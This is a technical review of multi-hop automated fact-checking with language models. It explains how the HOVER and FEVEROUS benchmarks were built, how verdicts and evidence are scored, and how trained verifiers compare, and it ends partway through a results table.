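# Automated fact-checking of multi-hop claims with language models on HOVER and FEVEROUS

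## The task, the main kinds of method and how answers are scored

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement, called the claim, is true and to find the evidence for that judgement. The label that a system gives the claim, such as supported, refuted or not enough information, is called the verdict. Many claims need only one source, but checking a multi-hop claim requires combining facts from several documents, each of which counts as one hop. Researchers compare systems for such claims mainly on HOVER and FEVEROUS, two benchmarks that take their evidence from English Wikipedia. Claims in HOVER draw on two to four articles, while the evidence in FEVEROUS may be in tables as well as sentences. Nearly all of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, to do the reading.

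*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the task with an example: "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in Canada". Cameron was born in Kapuskasing, Ontario, so the first half is true, and the article on him is enough to establish it. The second half doesn't name the director, so a checker has to find in the article on *Interstellar* that Christopher Nolan directed it before looking up Nolan, who was born in London. The claim is therefore false, but no single article is enough to show this.

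The order of the steps matters because Nolan's name does not occur in the claim, so a search on the claim's own words has nothing that points to him. The search might still return his article, which mentions *Interstellar* among his other films, but the searcher would have no reason to prefer that page until they knew the director's name. According to *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a good multi-hop claim should need at least one document that cannot be found just by matching the claim against documents. The paper counts hops by the number of supporting documents, so the Cameron claim has three. Refuting it takes only two documents, because Cameron's birthplace no longer matters once Nolan's is known. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gave its annotators the corresponding rule that every part of a supported claim needs evidence, while evidence against one part is enough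 to refute the whole claim.

### The usual steps and their origin

Most current systems descend from a design introduced with an earlier dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). It contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate stage, annotators used the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages to label each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

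The accompanying system first retrieves the five documents closest to the claim by TF-IDF, a word-matching measure that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a text and rare elsewhere. It then ranks the sentences in those documents the same way and keeps the top five. Finally, a trained model takes the claim and these five sentences as input and outputs one of the three labels.

That last step is a case of entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI), which is the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. The usual NLI labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral) correspond roughly to the three verdicts. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) points out that an NLI system must be given the claim and all the relevant sentences at the start. Fact-checking therefore adds a retriever, the component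 that searches a text collection for evidence. In 2018, training on general entailment did not by itself prepare a model for fact-checking. Given the correct sentences, a model that Thorne and colleagues had trained on FEVER labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly. The same kind of model, trained only on a general NLI dataset, labelled 38.54% correctly, not far above the third expected from guessing.

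Each step can lose evidence needed for the next. In the FEVER system, the five retrieved documents contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that required any, and the five sentences selected from those documents contained it for 44.22%. The model that had scored 80.82% with the correct sentences scored 52.09% with the retrieved ones.

FEVER is nevertheless easy for this kind of search, because more than 87% of its claims need information from only one article, according to Jiang and colleagues. Thorne and colleagues report that 12.15% of the claims have evidence from several pages. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, and checking it requires one page on the riots and another on Los Angeles County. A pipeline that searches once, using the claim's own words, works well for the large majority of claims but cannot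 look up a name that appears only after the first article has been read.

Later work keeps the general outline of the pipeline but changes its steps. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reduces the classical pipeline to two modules, a retriever and a verifier that predicts the verdict. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a first step, called decomposition, in which the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims before it looks for evidence and writes a justified verdict. Decomposing the Cameron claim would separate a statement about Cameron from a question about who directed the film.

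### Three evidence settings

A system's score depends heavily on how much of this work it has to do. Pan and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the gold-evidence setting, the system receives the passages that human annotators marked as sufficient and only has to judge the claim. For the Cameron claim, it would read three passages and have to recognize that London is not in Canada. In the open-book setting, the system must find the evidence itself in a large text collection, which is the introductory sections of 5.2 million Wikipedia pages for HOVER and 5.4 million full articles for FEVEROUS. In the closed-book setting, the system gets no evidence and must rely on the model's own knowledge of who directed *Interstellar* and where he comes from.

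Pan and colleagues ran one model, FLAN-T5, in all three settings, which makes the effect of the setting easy to see. For the open-book runs, they used BM25, another retriever that matches words, and gave the model the ten highest-ranked paragraphs. The scores below are macro-F1, where guessing between two equally common labels gives about 50. FEVEROUS-S contains the 2,962 claims from the FEVEROUS development set that need only sentences as evidence.

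| Claims | Gold evidence | Open-book | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, 2-hop | 73.69 | 69.02 | 48.27 |
| HOVER, 3-hop | 65.66 | 60.23 | 52.11 |
| HOVER, 4-hop | 58.08 | 55.42 | 51.13 |
| FEVEROUS-S | 90.81 | 63.73 | 55.16 |

Having to search for evidence lowers this model's score by 27 points on FEVEROUS-S. The drop is less than three points on 4-hop HOVER claims, but the score there had little room to fall, since it was only eight points above guessing even when the model was given the evidence. FLAN-T5 dates from 2022 and is weak by present standards. The gaps between columns are the useful part of the table, and a score is almost impossible to interpret unless its setting is also reported.

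The settings are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. A model trained on Wikipedia may have memorized Nolan's birthplace, so a gold-evidence or open-book score cannot show whether it used its memory or the passage it was given. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tries to limit this problem by using the development sets of HOVER and FEVEROUS instead of the training sets. The development sets are also public, so this can only partly solve the problem.

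### Four groups of method

Published tables usually group systems by how much training and explicit reasoning they use. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) has four groups. The pretrained methods, BERT-FC and LisT5, train a general-purpose language model to read a claim and its evidence together and output a verdict. The fine-tuned methods, such as DeBERTaV3-NLI, start from a model already trained at large scale on entailment or simpler fact-checking data. In-context methods put instructions and a few examples in the prompt of a large model, such as Codex, and leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Reasoning methods add explicit intermediate steps, such as sub-claims, questions or, in Pan and colleagues' system, a short program that a model writes for each claim.

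The label "pretrained" is misleading because the models in this group were also trained on the task. Pan and colleagues, whose results for this group are repeated in many later tables, trained both models on 20 randomly chosen examples from the benchmark being tested and averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. They also trained the fine-tuned group on 20 examples and put 20 examples into the prompts of the in-context group. The pretrained and fine-tuned models therefore differ in their earlier training. For example, DeBERTaV3-NLI had been trained on 885,242 pairs of texts before it saw any HOVER claims, while BERT-FC had not been trained on any such pairs.

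Readers who judge trained verifiers (models whose weights have been adjusted on labelled pairs of claim and evidence) by the pretrained rows will therefore underrate them. BERT-FC scores 50.68 on 2-hop HOVER claims in the open-book setting, about the same as guessing, but it was trained on only 20 of HOVER's 18,171 training claims. Sun and colleagues repeat this score unchanged in their own table.

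The group names also vary between papers. *Trification* (2025) lists BERT-FC, LisT5 and the NLI models under "fine-tuned", and separates systems that follow a fixed plan from agents that revise their plan. *ReflectFact* (2026) sorts its ten baselines into three categories. Checking what data a model learned from, and how much, is safer than relying on the heading above its row in a results table.

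### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

The simplest measure of a system's verdicts is accuracy, the share of claims that it labels correctly. Suppose a test contains 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, and a system correctly labels 40 of the supported claims and 30 of the unsupported ones. Its accuracy is 70 out of 100, or 70%.

Accuracy does not show how the errors fall between the labels, and F1 does. For a given label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims truly carrying the label that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

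F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the system answers "supported" 60 times and is correct 40 times. Its precision for that label is 40/60, its recall is 40/50, and its F1 is about 72.7. It answers "unsupported" 40 times and is correct 30 times, so its precision is 30/40, its recall is 30/50, and its F1 is about 66.7. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 69.7.

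Here accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly equal, but the gap between them grows as a system favors one answer. If the system judged all 50 supported claims correctly but only 20 of the 50 unsupported ones, its accuracy would be 70% and its macro-F1 about 67. A system that always answers "supported" has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is about 66.7 for "supported" and zero for "unsupported", so its macro-F1 is about 33. Random guessing gets half of each label right, so its precision, recall and macro-F1 are all about 50.

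Many published scores lie close to these two reference points. The figures apply almost unchanged to HOVER's development set, which has exactly 2,000 claims with each of its two labels. A macro-F1 of 55 is a small gain over guessing, and one in the forties often means that a system predicts one label much more often than the other. Pan and colleagues use macro-F1 as their main measure, as do Sun and colleagues, and *ReflectFact* reports it separately for each number of hops.

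### The joint score

Neither measure accounts for whether the system had good grounds for its verdict. On a two-label test, a system that never finds Nolan's article still has an even chance of calling the Cameron claim false. The joint score counts a claim as correct only if the system both finds the required evidence and gives the right verdict. Aly and colleagues score a claim as one if the label is right and the returned evidence includes at least one complete set of gold evidence, and zero otherwise, then average over all claims. Benchmarks define complete evidence differently, so their joint scores are not directly comparable.

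Requiring correct evidence as well as the right label can lower a score a great deal. The FEVER system had the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but only 31.87% once Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for supported and refuted claims. Part of that gap comes from labels the system got right by luck or from shallow clues. The rest comes at least partly from the annotation, since annotators do not find every sentence that would count as evidence. When Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the system's failures by hand, they found that in 21.85% of them it had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. A joint score is therefore strict and somewhat unfair to the system. Most of the recent tables leave it out, although *Veri-R1* (2025) reports joint accuracy beside label accuracy for both HOVER and FEVEROUS.

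### Four disputed questions

Researchers agree on most of these terms but disagree about what the results mean. Pan and colleagues report that splitting a claim into parts improves the verdict, while Sun and colleagues say it brings irrelevant people and passages into the check. Researchers also disagree about whether it is harder to find the evidence or to judge it, whether published scores can be compared when settings, training and measures vary from table to table, and whether results on claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia carry over to real misinformation. Aly and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing the limits of their own dataset, that real misinformation often takes true facts out of context.

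## How HOVER and FEVEROUS were made

Paid annotators wrote most of the text in HOVER and FEVEROUS from English Wikipedia, so a claim's difficulty and correct label depend partly on the instructions they followed. Jiang and colleagues wanted HOVER's claims to need many documents, so they extended short claims one article at a time. Aly and colleagues designed FEVEROUS to cover tables as well as text, and many of its claims need only one article.

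### Building a HOVER claim

HOVER was built from HotpotQA, an earlier set of questions that each take two Wikipedia articles to answer. Jiang and colleagues took about 12,000 of its question-answer pairs and asked crowd-workers to rewrite them as statements, without adding or omitting anything. For example, a question about where the band behind the album *Telos* was formed (answer: Indianapolis) became the claim that this band was formed in Indianapolis. Other workers then checked each claim, which stayed in the dataset only if at least two out of three approved it.

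One of these 2-hop claims is that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series and that this car dates from model year 2006. Checking it requires the articles on the car and on Carpentier. To add a third hop, a worker received one name from the claim and a handful of paragraphs from other articles that mentioned it, then chose one paragraph and used it to write a description that replaced the name. In this example, the worker replaced Carpentier's name using an article on the 1997 season of CART, an American racing series in which he was Rookie of the Year that year.

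Repeating the step with another name produces a 4-hop claim. The paper shows three that grew from the same 3-hop claim:

| Hops | Name removed | Description in its place | Article added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Patrick Carpentier | the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | 1997 CART season |
| 4 (version A) | Ford Fusion | the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives | Trevor Bayne |
| 4 (version B) | 1997 CART season | the season whose last round was the 1997 Marlboro 500 | 1997 Marlboro 500 |
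| 4 (version C) | NASCAR | the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway | Saugus Speedway |

All three 4-hop versions need four articles, but they require different searches. In version A, a checker can identify the car and the driver separately, in either order. In version B, the checker must look up the race to learn the season, then the season to learn the driver, before the driver's article is useful. The number of hops is therefore only a rough guide to how many steps depend on earlier ones, and results grouped by hops combine claims like A with claims like B.

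Workers could not leave the removed name anywhere in the claim, which made it hard to find by matching words. They normally had to include the title of the new article, which gives a search somewhere to start. They also split the longer claims into several sentences joined by pronouns. Claims average 19.0 tokens (words and punctuation marks) for 2 hops and 31.6 for 4 hops.

### Altering the claims

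The claims up to this point were meant to be true. To obtain unsupported ones, Jiang and colleagues altered copies of them in several ways:

- Workers made a claim more specific, for example by changing "appeared in" a film to "starred in".
- They made a claim more general, for example by changing the year 1907 to "the early 1900s".
- They negated some of the 2-hop claims.
- A language model called BERT replaced ordinary words, for example "songs" with "tracks".
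- A program swapped a name or nationality for another of the same type, so that the American director of *Shanghai Noon* became Danish.

An altered claim isn't necessarily false. Something that happened in 1907 also happened in the early 1900s, so the altered claims needed fresh labels.

Some rules were meant to keep the task fair. Models can learn that a claim containing "not" is usually false, so Jiang and colleagues selected negated claims so that 60% of them have no explicit negation word. One of these, for example, changes a "true" creature to an "imaginary" one. Workers were also not allowed to replace one place with another, such as Manhattan with New York, because checking the new claim would require geographical knowledge that the evidence does not contain.

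The automatic swaps were cruder. In one example from the paper, a list of a director's films ends with Steve Jaggi, a person, and in another the *New York Times* appears among the films. A reader could suspect either claim without opening Wikipedia, and a model given only HOVER's claims labeled them more accurately than chance.

### Why HOVER has only two labels

Workers labelled the altered 2-hop claims and all 3-hop and 4-hop claims as supported, refuted or not enough information. They could use the marked evidence, their knowledge of English and common sense, such as the fact that a person has only one birthplace. Five workers judged each claim, and Jiang and colleagues removed the 2,222 claims on which fewer than three agreed. The agreement score (kappa) was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

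The original 2-hop claims skipped this step and received the label "supported" automatically once the workers had approved the wording. The Carpentier claim shows a weakness of this shortcut, because its full wording has him "currently" driving the Ford Fusion, while the sentence the paper quotes from his article is in the past tense.

Workers had trouble separating "refuted" from "not enough information". Jiang and colleagues give the example "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film actually came out in 2008, but this doesn't affect the example.) "English" seems to contradict "American", so a worker might well choose "refuted". However, Bale could have starred in another film that year with an American director, so the correct label under the guidelines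 is "not enough information".

Replacing names with descriptions makes such cases common. A claim that names Nolan's film can be false because Nolan is English, but once the name is replaced with "a 2010 movie", the claim is false only if no 2010 movie fits the rest of the description. When Jiang and colleagues had another annotator label a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the new labels matched the majority labels. They merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, NOT-SUPPORTED, and agreement rose to 90%.

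The merged label solved the annotation problem but made the verdict less informative. A system that labels the Bale claim NOT-SUPPORTED is correct whether it found the claim false or found too little evidence to decide. Pan and colleagues call the two labels true and false, which is stronger than HOVER's annotation justifies. A "false" verdict on HOVER means only that the evidence does not establish the claim.

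Merging also did not help with unclearly worded claims. *Veri-R1* uses only 2-hop claims from HOVER, partly because of the number of ambiguous claims in the dataset, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) kept 281 of 300 sampled claims after checking them for ambiguity and wrong labels.

### Human accuracy on HOVER

Jiang and colleagues tested people on 100 claims with no time limit. When given all the gold evidence, the participants chose the dataset's label for 90% of the claims. Their accuracy was 92.6% with two hops, 88.4% with three and 87.2% with four, but the sample is too small to show that the decline is real. When participants had to find the evidence themselves, their accuracy was 88%.

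The human score of 90% is a useful reference point for systems given the gold evidence. Careful readers with the right documents disagree with about one label in ten, so a system that scored well above 90% would agree with the annotators more often than other people do. It might judge the evidence more accurately, or it might have learned the annotators' habits from the training claims. Sampling error alone makes the human score uncertain by about six points either way.

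### The size and balance of HOVER

HOVER has 26,171 claims. The test set contains 4,000 of them, evenly divided between the two labels, and the rest are distributed as follows:

| Hops | Training, supported | Training, not supported | Development, supported | Development, not supported | Development, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,496 | 2,556 | 521 | 605 | 1,126 |
| 3 | 3,271 | 2,813 | 968 | 867 | 1,835 |
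| 4 | 1,256 | 1,779 | 511 | 528 | 1,039 |
| All | 11,023 | 7,148 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

In the training set, about 72% of 2-hop claims are supported, compared with 41% of 4-hop claims. A model trained on the full set could learn that claims with fewer hops are more likely to be supported. This pattern would not help it on the development set, where close to half of the claims are supported at every number of hops.

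The 4,000 development claims are probably also less varied than 4,000 unrelated claims would be. For *MExAS*, a benchmark for exhaustive document search, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) traced the 22,171 training and development claims to 7,624 HotpotQA questions, about three per question. They kept one claim per question to avoid near-duplicates. Most papers on fact-checking use the full development set or a random sample of it, so a system that misunderstands one version of the Carpentier claim may well fail on the others too.

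Researchers rely on HOVER's development set because the test labels are not public. To get a test score, a team has to email its predictions to the dataset's creators. The dataset's website, HoVer, lists only two systems, the more recent from May 2021.

### HOVER's joint score

Under HOVER's joint score, which Jiang and colleagues call the HoVer score, a claim counts as correct if the system meets two conditions:

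1. It gives the right label.
2. It returns at least one gold sentence from every supporting document.

The score is the percentage of claims that meet both conditions. According to the HoVer website, the scorer uses only the first k + 1 documents that the system returns for a k-hop claim, and only the top two sentences from each. This allows at most six sentences for a 2-hop claim, eight for a 3-hop claim and ten for a 4-hop claim, so a system cannot raise its score by returning hundreds of sentences.

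For the 3-hop version of the Carpentier claim, the system must therefore return a marked sentence from each of the articles on the Ford Fusion, Carpentier and the 1997 CART season, with no more than one irrelevant article ranked among them. One sentence per article is enough, even if the annotators marked two. The rule is stricter for unsupported claims. For example, the two articles that lead to Nolan's birthplace are enough to show that the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* is false, but a system gets no credit unless it also returns the article on Cameron. People reached a HoVer score of 81% on the 100 sampled claims.

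### Building a FEVEROUS claim

FEVEROUS is more than three times as large as HOVER, with 87,026 claims. Its annotators started from a passage of Wikipedia instead of a question. The passage, called a highlight, was either four consecutive sentences or a table with 5 to 50 rows, and annotators received about two tables for every group of sentences. Aly and colleagues used each page only once. From each highlight, an annotator wrote three claims:

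- **Type I** uses only the highlight and its headings. Annotators had to combine several sentences or, where possible, several table cells, for example by comparing two scores or counting the teams that scored more than ten points.
- **Type II** also uses information from outside the highlight, either from the same page or from other pages.
- **Type III** is an altered version of one of the first two. The annotator made it more specific or more general, negated it, paraphrased it or replaced a name.

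The guidelines show how a Type II claim can gain a second hop. A Type I claim based on a table might be that Luke Summerfield had the most assists at the football club Shrewsbury Town in 2013. The Type II claim is that the player with the most assists there also played for Liverpool. As in HOVER, a description replaces the name, so a checker must identify the player before looking up his career.

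Aly and colleagues told annotators whether each Type I claim should be true or false, because people tend to write true claims when they can choose. Annotators could choose for the other types. The guidelines excluded subjective statements, figures of speech and contemporary political topics.

A different annotator then searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose the label, without knowing what the writer had intended. The evidence could be any combination of sentences, table cells, list items and captions. One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, says that Lewis B. Patten wrote the original story, and lists Patten's pen names. Two cells in the film's information box confirm the first two facts, and a sentence in the article on Patten confirms the pen names. Annotators could record up to three sets of evidence for a claim, each sufficient on its own.

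The annotators also chose the main difficulty in checking each claim. They selected multi-hop reasoning for 16% of claims, combining tables and text for 14%, numerical reasoning for about 10% and "other" for more than half. The multi-hop category includes claims that need two sections of the same article, which are not multi-hop in HOVER's sense. But some claims in the remaining categories do need several articles, as the *Red Sundown* claim does.

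### When a FEVEROUS claim counts as refuted

The boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" was a problem for FEVEROUS as it was for HOVER, but Aly and colleagues kept both labels and moved the boundary. Their example is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Her article describes her as a Colombian singer and mentions no connection with Canada. This does not strictly refute the claim, because she could have two nationalities. FEVER, the earlier dataset, required explicit evidence against a claim to label it "refuted", so under its rules the label would be "not enough information".

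Aly and colleagues considered that answer unnatural and added a question to the guidelines: "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the annotator answered yes, the label was "refuted". The rule relies on what a reader would expect a Wikipedia article to mention. An article on a singer would normally include a second nationality, so its absence counts as evidence against a claim that the singer has one.

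HOVER's annotators had nearly the opposite instruction. When unsure, they had to choose "not enough information" if the claim could still be true given the evidence. A model trained on one dataset can therefore learn a boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" that is wrong for the other, although HOVER's merged label hides most of the difference.

The misled rule is one likely reason why so few FEVEROUS claims are labelled "not enough information". Only 5% have this label, while 56% are supported and 39% are refuted. Aly and colleagues put a larger share of these claims in the test set, where they make up 19%, compared with 3% of the training set and 6% of the development set. On the development set, which most papers use to report scores, a system that never predicts this label loses at most six points of accuracy. It loses much more on macro-F1, which gives all three labels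 equal weight.

### How far the FEVEROUS annotators agreed

Aly and colleagues had more than one person label about a tenth of the FEVEROUS claims. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65, close to HOVER's 0.63. Kappa was 0.92 for the 42% of claims on which annotators had chosen exactly the same evidence, and 0.11 where their evidence did not overlap. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had chosen "not enough information", often a sign that this person had missed evidence the other had found.

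Aly and colleagues conclude that annotators disagree mostly because they choose different evidence, not because they interpret it differently. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Annotators are more likely to pick identical evidence for an easy claim with one obvious source, and they would agree more often on such claims anyway. The HOVER results are also evidence against the conclusion, since its annotators all saw the same evidence and still reached an agreement of only 0.63 with three labels. Long chains of descriptions and a finer boundary between the labels can evidently produce disagreement even when annotators don't have to search for evidence.

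The reasons annotators chose opposite labels included miscounting table cells, overlooking a false detail in a long claim, and struggling to find pages because their titles were not in the claim.

### The FEVEROUS score

The joint score for FEVEROUS, an average over all claims, requires a complete set of evidence. For a single claim, Aly and colleagues define it as:

Score(y, ŷ, 𝔼, Ê) = 1 if ŷ = y and E ⊆ Ê for at least one E in 𝔼; otherwise 0

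Here y is the correct label and ŷ is the system's label. 𝔼 is the collection of evidence sets the annotators recorded, E is any one of those sets, and Ê is the evidence the system returned. E ⊆ Ê means that everything in E is also in Ê.

A system may return at most 5 sentences and 25 table cells per claim. Aly and colleagues chose not to penalize irrelevant evidence within those limits because the annotators had probably missed some valid evidence, and a penalty would also lower the scores of systems that found it. For the *Red Sundown* claim, a system must return both cells and the sentence about Patten's pen names, and it scores zero if it misses any of the three. Claims labelled "not enough information" also need evidence, because annotators marked the most relevant passages for them.

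The two benchmarks differ in the evidence a system must retrieve. HOVER requires one sentence from each supporting document, while FEVEROUS requires every item in at least one of the recorded evidence sets. A system can therefore refute a FEVEROUS claim with evidence against just one part of it, if the annotators marked evidence against only that part. In HOVER, the system still needs evidence from every supporting document.

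### FEVEROUS-S, the version without tables

Many of the systems compared on FEVEROUS are not given its tables. Aly and Vlachos (2022), in *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, studied text retrieval, so they kept only the claims that need only sentences as evidence, about 41% of the dataset. They called this version FEVEROUS-S. In 2023, Pan and colleagues used the same name for the 2,962 development claims that met this condition, also because their system handled only text. Later papers compared their results with those of Pan and colleagues and adopted the same subset.

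These 2,962 claims are about 38% of the development set. The selection leaves out three kinds of claim that Aly and colleagues had made a point of including:

- claims that rest on tables alone
- claims that call for counting or arithmetic over cells, such as which country won the most gold medals, where the annotators had to mark the whole column
- claims that combine a table with text, such as the one about *Red Sundown*

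Some numerical claims remain, because sentences contain numbers too. Pan and colleagues define the task with only two verdicts, so their system never has to label a claim as having insufficient evidence.

Checking the claims that remain in FEVEROUS-S is much closer to ordinary reading comprehension, which helps explain why FLAN-T5, given the gold evidence, did so much better on them than on HOVER's 4-hop claims. A high score on FEVEROUS-S is little evidence that a model can handle tables, and it may not be much evidence of multi-hop reasoning either, because few FEVEROUS claims have that as their main difficulty.

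Papers often write "FEVEROUS" when they mean the subset. Pan and colleagues do so themselves in their table of closed-book results. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) names FEVEROUS as one of its two benchmarks but discards every claim involving table cells. Sun and colleagues use the name FEVEROUS-S but describe its contents as "simplified claims", although Pan and colleagues selected claims without rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, use "FEVEROUS" for a collection that includes the tables. The surest way to tell which version a paper used is to check its data description for the figure 2,962 or a statement that the claims need only sentence evidence.

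## The case for training a dedicated verifier

Researchers who train verifiers see judging a claim against a passage as a narrow task that a small model, trained on the right examples, can do nearly as well as a large general-purpose model, faster and at a fraction of the cost. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) supports this with a test on about 13,000 claims, most of them written by language models, each paired with one or more documents. The best MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims), compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running it on the whole test cost $0.24, while GPT-4 cost $107. GPT-3.5 cost $4.75 but scored 69.6%. These models and prices are from 2024, so the exact ratios are out of date.

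The cost of each check matters because even a short text can require many. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues add that developers use verifiers to score a model's answers while training it to be more factual, which would be impractical with a very large verifier. A trained classifier with fixed weights also gives the same input the same score every time, whereas a chatbot that samples its words can change its answer.

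Tang, Laban and Durrett assume that a single document is enough to support each claim. Most of the evidence on whether a small verifier is also good enough for claims that combine several articles comes from HOVER and FEVEROUS.

### How a BERT-type verifier reaches a verdict

Jiang and colleagues built their verifier for HOVER on BERT, which dates from 2018. A verifier of this type works in five steps:

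1. It joins the claim and the evidence into one sequence of tokens, with a special marker at the start and another between the two texts.
2. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using all the others, so "born in Canada" in the claim can affect how the model represents "London" in the evidence, and the reverse.
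4. It takes the final vector at the start marker, which serves as a summary of the whole pair, and computes one score per label from it.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable label.

The last two steps compute p = softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector at the start marker, W and b are weights, and softmax turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities that add up to 1. For each labelled pair in training, the loss is −log p(correct label). The loss is about 0.69 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Training adjusts W, b and the weights inside BERT to lower this loss.

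This procedure has no separate step for working out who directed *Interstellar*. The model has to connect Nolan with the film and with London in a single pass, and it returns only a label and a probability. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, enough for a few sentences of evidence but not for several long passages.

### Five verifiers with different training

The trained verifiers that appear most often in later tables are the five that Pan and colleagues compared in 2023. These are their macro-F1 scores with gold evidence:

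| Verifier | Base model | Earlier training on entailment or fact-checking | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-FC | BERT-large | none | 53.40 | 50.90 | 50.86 | 74.71 |
| LisT5 | T5-large | none | 56.15 | 53.76 | 51.67 | 77.88 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and FEVER | 74.62 | 62.23 | 57.98 | 88.28 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | DeBERTaV3-large | MNLI, ANLI, LingNLI, WANLI and FEVER | 77.22 | 65.98 | 60.49 | 91.98 |
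| MULTIVERS | Longformer | FEVER | 68.86 | 59.87 | 55.67 | 86.03 |

BERT-FC follows the five steps above. LisT5 uses T5, a model that generates text, and puts all the candidate evidence sentences into a single input. MULTIVERS uses Longformer, which is designed for long documents, so it can process more evidence at once. RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 are improved successors to BERT. ANLI, one of the entailment datasets in the table, contains examples that people wrote to cause errors in earlier models.

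Earlier training on similar tasks evidently matters a great deal when a verifier gets only 20 examples from the benchmark. DeBERTaV3-NLI, previously trained on 885,242 pairs, leads BERT-FC by 24 points on 2-hop claims. It also has the best 2-hop score in the comparison, ahead of the much larger Codex (70.63) and the program-guided system that Pan and colleagues proposed (75.65). Longer input gave MULTIVERS no visible advantage, perhaps because gold evidence is usually short.

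DeBERTaV3-NLI loses its lead on claims that require more hops. Its score drops 17 points from 2-hop to 4-hop claims, and Codex is three points ahead on the 4-hop claims. Pan and colleagues conclude that training on simple claims helps with moderately complex ones but carries over less well as the number of hops rises. Their conclusion is reasonable, since most FEVER claims need evidence from only one article.

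### Twenty training examples or 18,171

The results are very different when a verifier trains on the whole HOVER training set. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, on all 18,171 training claims. With gold evidence, it labelled 81.2% of the development claims correctly. The table compares this result with a run without evidence and with the BERT-FC scores from 2023.

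| Hops | Full training, gold evidence (accuracy) | Full training, no evidence (accuracy) | BERT-FC, 20 examples, gold evidence (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.8 | 57.5 | 53.40 |
| 3 | 83.5 | 67.7 | 50.90 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 63.6 | 50.86 |

The difference between accuracy and macro-F1 hardly affects this comparison, since an accuracy of 81.2% on HOVER's balanced development set implies a macro-F1 of at least 80.5. The inputs may have differed a little, because Pan and colleagues describe gold evidence as documents while Jiang and colleagues gave their model sentences. This is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points, especially since BERT-FC uses the larger version of BERT. The obvious explanation is the number of training examples. Even without evidence, a fully trained BERT did better than BERT-FC did with all the gold evidence.

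Full training also removed the steady decline in scores as the number of hops increased. The 2020 model did best on 3-hop claims and was only about one point worse on 4-hop than on 2-hop claims. DeBERTaV3-NLI's decline therefore probably reflects its training data, and is weak evidence that one-pass verifiers cannot handle four documents.

The column without evidence makes the result less impressive. The model reached 63.7% overall from the claims alone, so it had learned something about how HOVER's writers and programs altered them. Evidence added 22 points on 2-hop claims but only about 15 on 4-hop claims. The even performance across depths may therefore come partly from clues in the wording, which are stronger in the longer claims and would not help on claims from another source.

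Jiang and colleagues also tested the verifier on evidence their system retrieved. The model trained on gold evidence fell to 67.6%, only four points above the score without evidence. A second model, trained on retrieved evidence, reached 73.7%. But its joint score, which also requires evidence from every supporting document, was 14.5%, against 14.9% for the first. Both models received the same retrieved sentences, so nearly all the extra correct labels must have come from claims with incomplete evidence. Training on imperfect evidence improved the model's guesses when facts were missing, which raises accuracy but gives users little reason to trust the verdict.

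### Verifiers that read text and tables

FEVEROUS has almost four times as many training claims as HOVER, but a verifier for it also has to process tables. Aly and colleagues used RoBERTa and converted the tables to text. The input contains the sentences and each cell with its page title, section titles and nearest row and column headers. For the claim about *Red Sundown*, the input would include the name Martin Berkeley next to the header "Screenplay by", followed by the sentence on Patten's pen names. This format loses much of the table's layout, but it lets the model compare cells and sentences directly.

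With gold evidence, Aly and colleagues report these F1 scores on the development set:

| Training | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
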